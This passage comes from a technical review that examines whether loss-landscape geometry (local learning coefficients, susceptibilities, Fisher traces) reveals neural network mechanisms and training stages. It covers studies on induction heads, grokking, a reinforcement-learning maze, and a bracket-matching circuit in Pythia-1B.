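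Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. However, Lee and colleagues tried many sampling settings and showed the ones that agreed best with retraining, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. A formula they derived from the learning dynamics is better evidence, because it gives the same pattern without sampling. Damped classical influence functions also showed the pattern when computed at successive checkpoints, although researchers usually compute them only at the end of training.

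Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for just 100 epochs at a time. Removing it harmed learning about the cat most at around epoch 3,000 and helped most at around epoch 6,000. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier. In this network, the influence curve correctly predicted when an intervention would matter.

### What a single score leaves out

Lee and colleagues point out that unrolling methods, which add up a training example's effects over the whole run, can hide opposing contributions. If an example lowers the loss on a query by 0.3 in one stage and raises it by 0.3 in another, its total effect is zero. That total may correctly predict what would have happened if the example had been absent throughout, but it doesn't show that the example affected the query in both stages.

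A score calculated only at the final checkpoint describes how the finished network would respond to extra weight on a training example. This effect can have the opposite sign from the one the example had when the network was learning the relevant distinction. To study how an ability developed, researchers need a separate score for each stage of training.

### Timing the induction circuit

Lee and colleagues averaged influence over classes of tokens in Pythia-14M. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence between tokens in repeated sequences strengthened from about step 128 until about step 30,000, then weakened. Other researchers had already found that the induction circuit in Pythia models starts to form and peaks at similar times.

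The public checkpoints were too far apart to date the change precisely, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They measured losses on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeats the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so repetition was the only pattern that could help with prediction. The losses on the repeated halves of different sequences suddenly began to move together, while the losses on the first halves did not.

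The attention scores of the heads that later became induction heads started to rise just before this happened. Measuring influence therefore accurately identified when the change occurred, but did not detect it any earlier than examining the heads directly.

Lee and colleagues ran a stronger test by intervening in the training of a transformer with 3 million parameters. They multiplied the loss on tokens in repeated patterns by four, for only 500 steps at a time, and expected this to help most when the baseline model's influence scores showed that repeated patterns were reinforcing each other.

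Early interventions delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming properly. An intervention at steps 2,000–2,500 made little difference. Interventions starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in the baseline model.

All the runs had the same initial weights and data order, so the differences between them come from the timing of the intervention. The best window might be different with another initialization. In the *Patterning* experiment described earlier, multiplying the loss on similar tokens by four throughout training made induction heads form sooner. The harm from a brief early intervention may therefore come partly from removing the extra loss weight afterwards.

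### Grokking as a test case

Researchers often study grokking with addition modulo a prime number. A network first memorizes the sums it has seen, and much later it begins to get the others right.

If the general solution has a lower LLC than the memorized one, the theory favours it when both have the same loss, and the LLC should fall when the network groks. The theory doesn't predict when this will happen, because the amount of training data stays fixed during training.

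Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, using a two-layer network whose 1,024 hidden units square their inputs. They trained it to add modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new sums increased sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during the fall. The LLC estimate used only training data, so it wasn't simply measuring performance on the new sums.

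The direction of the fall agrees with the theory, but the paper's exact formulas do not explain it. For $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$ hidden units, they give

$$\tfrac12 p(2p-1) \approx 2{,}783 \;\le\; \lambda_{\text{memorizing}} \;\le\; \tfrac12 pK = 27{,}136, \qquad \lambda_{\text{general}} = \tfrac12 K(3p-1) = 80{,}896.$$

These values are far higher for the general solution than for the memorizing one, but the explanation requires the opposite. The comparison is also uneven because the memorizing formula holds the hidden units' incoming weights fixed, while the general formula lets all the weights vary.

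Cullen and colleagues note that the general solution would have a lower coefficient if it effectively used fewer units. For its coefficient to fall below the upper limit for memorizing, it could use at most 343 of the 1,024 units. But they found that the final estimate of the coefficient grew linearly with the number of units, which they take as a sign that wider networks use their extra units.

The localization strength $\gamma$ can also affect the apparent size of the fall. Suppose 1,000 directions keep a true total coefficient of 500 while their curvature drops from 0.3 to 0.1. With $n\beta = 1000$ and $\gamma = 100$, the quadratic formula gives estimates that fall from 375 to 250. With $\gamma = 1$, the same drop in curvature lowers the estimates only from 498 to 495.

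This is a real possibility for the transition Cullen and colleagues observed, because the Hessian's trace, the sum of its curvatures, peaked and fell along with the LLC estimate. After the transition, the trace rose while the estimate kept falling. A general drop in curvature cannot explain that later fall, although a few directions could have become steeper while many others flattened.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. Borrowing an idea from chemistry, he hypothesized that the delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorizing solution and the general one.

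The fitted line sloped downwards, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in the delay. The formula as printed implies an upward slope, and its definition of the change conflicts with the sign he assigns to it, so it is unclear which result would have counted against the hypothesis. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada leaves barrier height for future work. A second test, on small networks that go through several transitions, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect the transitions.

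Another of his experiments shows how the sampling settings can distort LLC estimates. When he fitted polynomials, the estimates were below the expected value of about half the degree, and they were lower when the inputs covered a narrower range. He suggests that restricting the inputs makes different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials can't agree at every point of an interval, and they can agree on all 500 of his data points only if the degree is at least 500.

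The Gaussian term is a more likely explanation at lower degrees. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average square of $x^{20}$ is about $2\times10^{-14}$, so the coefficient on $x^{20}$ barely affects the loss. With $\gamma = 1$, which he used, that coefficient adds almost nothing to the estimated LLC, although it adds one half to the true LLC.

### A prediction for reinforcement learning

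In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and training increases the rewards they bring. Regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the network's average reward, takes the place of loss. Elliott and colleagues extended the free-energy formula to regret. They predicted that training would move through plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. The LLC prediction is the more informative one because other researchers had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning.

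They tested it with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The network usually went through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
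| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

These averages come from 25 separately trained networks. Elliott and colleagues identified each phase by comparing the network's action probabilities with the three strategies, without using the LLC. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly. The LLC estimate rose rapidly at the transitions, as predicted.

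Elliott and colleagues' study has the clearest theoretical prediction of the studies here that follow the LLC through training, but it predicts only the direction of the change, not the step at which a transition occurs or the size of the rise. They also chose the training settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the network skipped the second phase and went straight from moving at random to finding the cheese. The theory applies only to local minima of the regret that meet a further technical condition, which has to be checked separately for the two earlier phases.

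The LLC estimate also drifted down during the third phase in every run, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training was moving the weights to simpler settings that produce the same strategy. If so, the LLC can change when the network stores a strategy differently, even if its behaviour stays the same.

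## Does loss geometry identify the mechanisms a network uses?

The case for reading mechanisms from loss geometry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's internal structure affects the loss surface near its trained weights.
2. Averages over the local posterior measure those effects.
3. SGLD estimates the averages well enough.
4. Patterns in the estimates therefore reveal the structure.

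A mechanism is an account of which parts of the network carry out a computation, what information they pass to each other, and how this leads to the output. Knowing that a part matters is not enough to identify the mechanism.

### Whether structure shows in the loss surface

Elliott and Murfet assume the first premise without argument. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the best argument for it. Changing the weights of an attention head changes the head's output, and pasting that changed output into the original network gives exactly the same predictions as changing the weights. A small change to the weights is therefore also an intervention on the activations, and the loss surface reflects the effects of many such interventions.

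They also prove that a component's LLC is half the number of independent ways in which changing its weights can alter the predictions, provided that this number is constant near $w^*$. That condition excludes many of the degenerate points that singular learning theory was developed to handle.

One objection is that differently organized networks can have the same average loss. Let one model predict $y$ as $ua + vb$, and another as

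$$\frac{(u+v)\,a + (u-v)\,b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are independent with variance one and $y$ is noise around zero, the average excess loss is $\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12v^2$ for both models, so their loss surfaces have the same Hessian and local learning coefficient (LLC). But each weight acts on one input in the first model and on both inputs in the second.

Losses on individual examples can distinguish these models. For an example with $a=2$ and $b=0$, the loss depends only on $u$ in the first model and on both weights in the second. This is a good reason to use susceptibilities, which give a separate score for each token, instead of the LLC alone.

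Even then, loss geometry can't reveal some differences in mechanism. A network that multiplies two inputs by a shared weight $w$ and then adds the results makes the same prediction, at every $w$, as one that adds the inputs first and then multiplies by $w$. Only the intermediate values show which order a network uses.

The LLC is also a poor measure of how much a component matters. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is normally distributed with mean $s\theta$ and variance one, trained to $\theta=1$. Its LLC is $\tfrac12$ for every positive $s$, but setting $\theta$ to zero changes the predictions by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $s^2/2$, which is 0.005 for $s=0.1$ and 50 for $s=10$.

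### A circuit identified by interventions alone

Most earlier comparisons between geometry and mechanisms used small networks. Ji and colleagues used Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. They studied how it continues strings of nested brackets such as "( [ ] )", where the correct closing bracket always matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

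The model is only moderately good at predicting closing brackets. It ranks the right one first among all tokens at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its mistakes are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. When only the four closing brackets are compared, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

They first identified the circuit without any geometry. They removed components one at a time, then restored them to a damaged network until it recovered 80% of its preference for the right bracket. They also examined attention patterns, trained linear probes to read quantities from the activations, and replaced outputs along single paths between components. This gave 26 components in five stages:

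- Nine components encode the current token.
- Eight update a record of the open brackets.
- Five heads retrieve the type of the most recent unclosed bracket.
- One MLP converts that type into a closing bracket.
- Three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

They tested this account on new strings. In the components that write the record of open brackets, removing the 24 directions that carry it lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is incomplete, because restricting the components to the directions it includes preserves only 76% of the model's preference for the right bracket, but it is specific enough to compare with loss geometry.

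To measure the geometry, they perturbed the weights of one component at a time. Their loss was the KL divergence from the trained model's own predictions, averaged over the bracket positions. Like the behavioural loss that Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2024, it has its minimum at $w^*$ at every checkpoint. They also defined a region where predictions are preserved, in which the divergence is at most 0.02, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no group of weights moves by more than half its typical size.

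### How well geometry agrees with ablation

At the last checkpoint, the estimated LLCs of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of ablating each one. The correlation was 0.51 among the attention heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs, so the overall correlation doesn't just reflect the difference between the two kinds of component. The estimates came from a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step, which avoids SGLD's step-size error.

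On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was −0.18. This is a serious failure for a method meant to find mechanisms in ordinary language models. However, the natural text contained only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and nobody had identified the circuit on natural text.

The result also depends on how the perturbations are scaled. In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues scaled them to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When they instead perturbed every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlations were 0.86 on the synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true LLC doesn't depend on this choice but the estimates do, so the choice can determine whether geometry and ablation appear to agree. The second experiment also used a different overall perturbation size, so the scaling method may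 not explain the whole difference.

They followed the components through training by measuring each one's Fisher trace (the sum of its curvatures) and ablation effect at all 154 public checkpoints. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

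Much of this is a trend shared by the whole model. Replacing each component's own ablation effect with the median component's gave 0.50, almost the same, while replacing it with a random other component's gave 0.26. In 82% of cases, a component's Fisher trace tracked its own ablation effect better than it typically tracked another component's, so some of the signal is specific to individual components. But the Fisher trace shows when ablation effects change across the model much better than it shows where they change.

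It hardly distinguishes the circuit either. The correlation was 0.56 for the 26 components in the circuit and 0.49 for the other 118.

A component's curvature depends on the rest of the network as well as on its own weights. Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks from pairs of checkpoints to find out which weights had changed a component's Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, the earlier layers that feed it for 35%, and most of the rest of the network for 44%. Late in training, the Fisher traces rose because the components' inputs changed, even though the components' own weights would have lowered them. A bend in the curve of one component's Fisher trace can therefore come from learning elsewhere in the network.

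Measuring components separately can also miss much of what they do together when they are redundant. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads lowered the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80 logits, but the drops from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Through training, the sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracked the sum of their individual effects (0.71 for changes), but not the effect of removing them together (0.03).

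These comparisons concern how much a component matters, but Ji and colleagues also ran a small test of what a component does. They sampled eight settings of the weights of a late attention head that helps choose the closing bracket, and recorded how each setting changed the head's output. They then kept only the parts of those changes that lay along the three directions representing the choice between closing brackets. On synthetic strings, these parts produced 67% as much divergence as the full changes, while random sets of 94 directions produced 3% to 4%. The head's sensitivity on these strings is thus closely connected with its role in the circuit, though on natural text the same three directions produced only 5%.

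Ji and colleagues already knew the five stages, so none of these tests shows whether someone could find them from geometry alone. The high correlations would also hold if every component had a different role but the same importance.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

The third premise, that SGLD estimates the posterior averages, has its best support in deep linear networks with known coefficients. Ji and colleagues tested whether the sampled networks still behave like the trained one, which those benchmarks don't measure.

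They ran SGLD on five components and on the whole of Pythia-1B, at four checkpoints, with a localization strength of 100 and the other settings taken from a standard software library. None of the 48 chains ended in the region where predictions are preserved. After 160 steps, the median chain had moved the weights by about three times their typical size with the smaller of two step sizes and about seven times with the larger.

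The LLC estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions. The chains had in effect fine-tuned the model on a small batch of bracket strings, which lowered the loss but greatly changed the predictions.

Stronger localization doesn't solve this. To limit the movement to 5% of a weight's typical size, $\gamma$ has to be about 700,000. The loss gradient then has almost no effect on the chain, so the samples come from the Gaussian term alone. Such samples can still measure the average curvature, but they no longer show which directions the data constrain.

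Sampling chains that move far from the trained weights can produce a plausible LLC curve for the wrong reason. In a sweep over every component and checkpoint, with much weaker localization, the whole-model LLC estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the model's loss on the brackets. At the last checkpoint, the perturbed model's loss was 10.6, close to the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among all tokens. If the noise always raises the loss to about the same level, the increase over the trained loss grows as the trained loss falls. The LLC estimate would then rise during training simply because the model had improved.

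This can't be the whole explanation, because after step 2,000, assuming a constant ruined loss accounted for only 18% or 49% of the variation, depending on the version of the task. The estimates for single components also tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. The correlation between changes at neighbouring checkpoints was 0.02, so the estimates follow slow trends and are little help in identifying when something changed.

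The SGLD settings allowed the chains to go where they did. With $\gamma = 100$, the local posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 in a flat direction, several times the size of a typical weight in this model, so a perfect sampler would go there too. The problem is therefore with the second premise, because averages over that posterior mostly describe networks that behave differently from the trained one.

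Ji and colleagues tested one model on one task, so their results don't show that the sampling chains in Baker and colleagues' 3-million-parameter transformer moved too far from the trained network. The induction pattern in that transformer also recurred in separately trained copies, but this doesn't rule the problem out, because four similar networks could break in similar ways. Recording how far the predictions drift during sampling would settle the question and take little extra work.

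### Curvature, or something beyond it

Ji and colleagues found that curvature almost fully described the loss inside the region where predictions are preserved. The average loss differed from its quadratic approximation by a median of 0.04% for perturbations of 2.5% of a weight's typical size, and by 0.65% for perturbations of 10%. The LLC estimates at the last checkpoint ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997.

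They also measured the first correction to the quadratic approximation, which grows as the fourth power of the perturbation. This quartic term followed a trend shared across the model and did not track the effect of ablating an individual component. It did track the estimates from the SGLD chains that had left the region, with a correlation of 0.50 after adjusting for the Fisher trace and the same other factors. They conclude that the part of such a sampler's estimates that curvature doesn't explain reflects this shared trend.

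The theory of susceptibilities predicts a useful signal beyond curvature. Elliott and Murfet look for this signal in the third derivatives of the loss, so it vanishes when the loss is quadratic. Ji and colleagues average the losses at $u$ and $-u$, which cancels every cubic term. Their small quartic correction is therefore not evidence against a cubic signal.

They also sampled the full loss of seven components without this averaging. At the smallest radius, the LLC estimates were within 1.2% of the quadratic ones, although the chains did not converge reliably at the highest values of $n\beta$. That is better evidence that the cubic terms hardly affect the LLC. But terms that barely affect the LLC can still have a large effect on susceptibilities. Take a model with one weight and the loss

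$$L(w) = \tfrac12w^2 + \tfrac16w^3 + \tfrac1{24}w^4.$$

With $n\beta = 1000$ and no Gaussian term, the cubic and quartic terms change the LLC estimate by less than 0.02%. Now consider two examples:

| Loss on the example | How it differs from the average | Susceptibility, in units of $1/(n\beta)^2$ | With only $\tfrac12w^2$ in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L(w) + w$ | Has a gradient at $w^*$ | +0.5 | 0 |
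| $L(w) + \tfrac12w^2$ | Has twice the curvature | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first example's susceptibility comes entirely from the cubic term and is as large as the effect of doubling an example's curvature. One side of the dispute could therefore be right about the LLC and the other about susceptibilities.

To separate a real higher-order signal from the effects of a sampler that has left the region, one would have to measure susceptibilities inside it. Ji and colleagues' paired perturbations make this possible:

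1. Draw perturbations in pairs, $u$ and $-u$, from a narrow Gaussian. Keep a pair only if both members preserve the predictions.
2. For each pair, calculate half the sum and half the difference of the component's excess loss. Do the same for each token's loss, after subtracting the average loss.
3. Across pairs, the covariance of the half-sums gives the part of the susceptibility that comes from curvature and other even terms. The average product of the half-differences gives the part that comes from gradients and third derivatives. Because the draws are symmetric, the two parts add up to the total.
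4. Repeat this with smaller perturbations, then compare the patterns over tokens with those from ordinary SGLD.

Both parts shrink as the fourth power of the perturbation, so a real cubic signal would keep its share of the total and its pattern over tokens as the perturbation gets smaller. It should also predict the results of new interventions on the circuit better than the curvature part alone. The familiar patterns describe damaged networks if they appear only in chains that leave the region. If they appear inside the region but only in the half-sums, curvature is enough to explain them.

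The test would need many more draws than the 128 pairs that Ji and colleagues used for each component, because with 128 pairs the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.09. The test also covers only the case where the Gaussian term dominates. At large $n\beta$ the cubic term makes the posterior asymmetric, and one would have to reweight the draws to allow for this.

Pairs of components show a hint of useful structure beyond curvature. Ji and colleagues measured how scaling one component's output changes the network's response to scaling another's, then removed the part that the individual responses could explain. Through training, the remainder correlated weakly with the extra effect of ablating both components together. The median correlation for pairs in the circuit was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three independent batches of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs.

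### Measuring curvature directly

If curvature accounts for most of the signal, researchers can estimate the Fisher trace instead of running sampling chains. They can do this by multiplying the Fisher matrix by a few dozen random vectors, which requires no burn-in and avoids the risk of a chain diverging.

The idea of working directly with flat directions is older than this dispute. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2024 approach attributes each flat direction to a cause inside the network, which neither an LLC nor a Fisher trace does. They also advise measuring complexity at a chosen level of loss, which suits a network whose curvatures have no clear gap between steep and flat. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in Pythia-1B, where the number of directions that count as constrained kept growing as they raised $n\beta$.

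The table gives the median correlation between changes in ablation effects and changes in each of several summaries of the local geometry. All the correlations adjust for loss, weight size and training step, and those below the first row also adjust for the Fisher trace.

| Summary | Own ablation effect, circuit | Own ablation effect, other components | Median component's ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
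| Fisher trace | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic part | 0.02 | −0.09 | – |

The gain Fisher is the curvature of the loss as a component's whole output is scaled up or down. It does by far the best, and its signal is specific to the component. But scaling an output down slightly is a weak form of ablation, so this result mostly shows that small ablations predict large ones, and it is weak evidence that the geometry of the weights identifies a mechanism. The gain Fisher is still useful because it doesn't require choosing a replacement for the missing output.

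The number of constrained directions comes from the LLC formula for a quadratic loss, at settings where each steep direction adds about one half to the LLC. This measure is the closest of the four to the LLC's intended meaning, but it works worst on the circuit, which is the most important case. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component's effect grows mainly along directions that the data already constrain, so the curvature in those directions rises but their number stays the same.

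### Similar measurements, different futures

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether two checkpoints from separate training runs that give similar measurements are at the same stage and would respond alike to further training. The experiments used one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97.

Truong defined a checkpoint's state by its response to a specific push, which was tripling the weight decay for 200 steps. The response was the difference in test loss after 500 steps between this run and an otherwise identical one without the push. Truong measured the response three times for each checkpoint, using different random batches. On ten new pairs of training runs, the responses varied little between repeats compared with how much they varied between checkpoints, with a reliability of 0.93. Response is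 therefore a measurable property of a checkpoint, at least for this push and this length of time.

Truong then took 15 measurements of each checkpoint's weights, internal representations and gradients. Within a run, the measurements predicted differences in response better than weight norm and loss did alone, but they were much less useful for matching checkpoints across runs. Adding them appeared to improve the matches by 16.1%. However, in a placebo test that shuffled the new information between runs, 30% of the shuffles did at least as well.

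Measurements can predict how checkpoints respond and still fail to match checkpoints that respond alike. Suppose we describe each checkpoint by two numbers, and only the first affects its response. Checkpoint A is at $(0,0)$, B at $(0,5)$ and C at $(1,0)$. A regression would give the second number no weight and correctly predict that A and B respond alike. Matching by distance would pair A with C, because C is closer to A than B is.

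The same problem can affect maps and clusters of susceptibilities, which rely on distances between tokens. Gordon and colleagues removed the response shared by all heads before clustering. This removes the largest pattern of this kind, but the remaining distances may still not reflect how the network processes the tokens.

The negative result is less firm than Truong suggests, because the test could have missed a real signal of the measured strength. In the positive control that Truong cites as evidence of sensitivity, the test detected an artificial signal only when it was substantially stronger than the one in the real measurements. The study also covers only one task and one kind of push, and it did not include LLCs or susceptibilities. Running the same matching test on susceptibilities would show whether two networks with similar response matrices also respond alike when their training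 data change.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

The best-known theoretical objection is that developers train networks by gradient descent, while the theory describes a Bayesian posterior. How much this matters depends on the claim. The local posterior can be used to probe the loss surface around any set of weights, however training found them, so a component map like Baker and colleagues' doesn't require training to be Bayesian. Explanations of why a network has its structure do require training to be at least roughly Bayesian, because they assume that it tends to find solutions with a low LLC. Predictions about stages of training have the same requirement.

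Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a partial reason to expect such a preference from noisy gradient descent. The paper studies the process

$$dX_t = -\beta\,\nabla V(X_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB_t,$$

where $V$ is a loss whose minimum is zero, $B_t$ is random noise of equal strength in every direction, and $\beta$ is large. This is SGLD in the limit of small steps. The process starts at a point of zero loss and can't move far from the set of such points, but the noise makes it wander along that set.

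In the earlier example $u^2v^4$, the points of zero loss away from the origin have an LLC of $\tfrac12$ on the $v$ axis and $\tfrac14$ on the $u$ axis. Suppose that the process starts on the $v$ axis, where $u = 0$:

1. The noise keeps pushing $u$ slightly away from zero, and the gradient keeps pushing it back.
2. While $u$ is away from zero, the gradient also has a component along $v$, which points towards $v=0$ because the valley is wider there.
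3. Averaging over the fast movements of $u$ gives a steady drift of $-2/v$. Its strength is 2 at $v=1$ and 20 at $v=0.1$, and it grows without limit near the origin.
4. The process reaches the origin, can't return to the $v$ axis, and continues along the $u$ axis, where the LLC is lower.

Larsson extends this picture to any analytic loss. The points of zero loss fall into groups by LLC and multiplicity, and the limiting motion goes from higher LLCs towards lower ones. Unlike earlier results about flat minima, this one doesn't require the Hessian to have positive curvature in every direction leading away from the minima.

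Larsson has not yet proved where training ends. The paper derives a candidate for the limiting motion within each group but doesn't prove that the process converges to it, or that the motions in different groups join into a single process. The assumption of equal noise in every direction fits SGLD better than ordinary training, where the noise comes from the choice of batches and depends on the direction. The theory also excludes ReLU networks, because their loss is not analytic. Larsson studies the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's theorems connect generalization to the population loss.

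Even a complete proof would cover only part of what researchers want to explain. Larsson describes motion among solutions with equal loss, which is relevant to cases such as grokking, where training accuracy hardly changes while the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) falls. But in many of the stages researchers have identified, the loss drops while the LLC rises, which a preference for low LLCs at equal loss doesn't predict. Large language models also don't reach a minimum of their training loss, and Larsson leaves open whether a similar theory could describe motion among solutions that are only close to a minimum.
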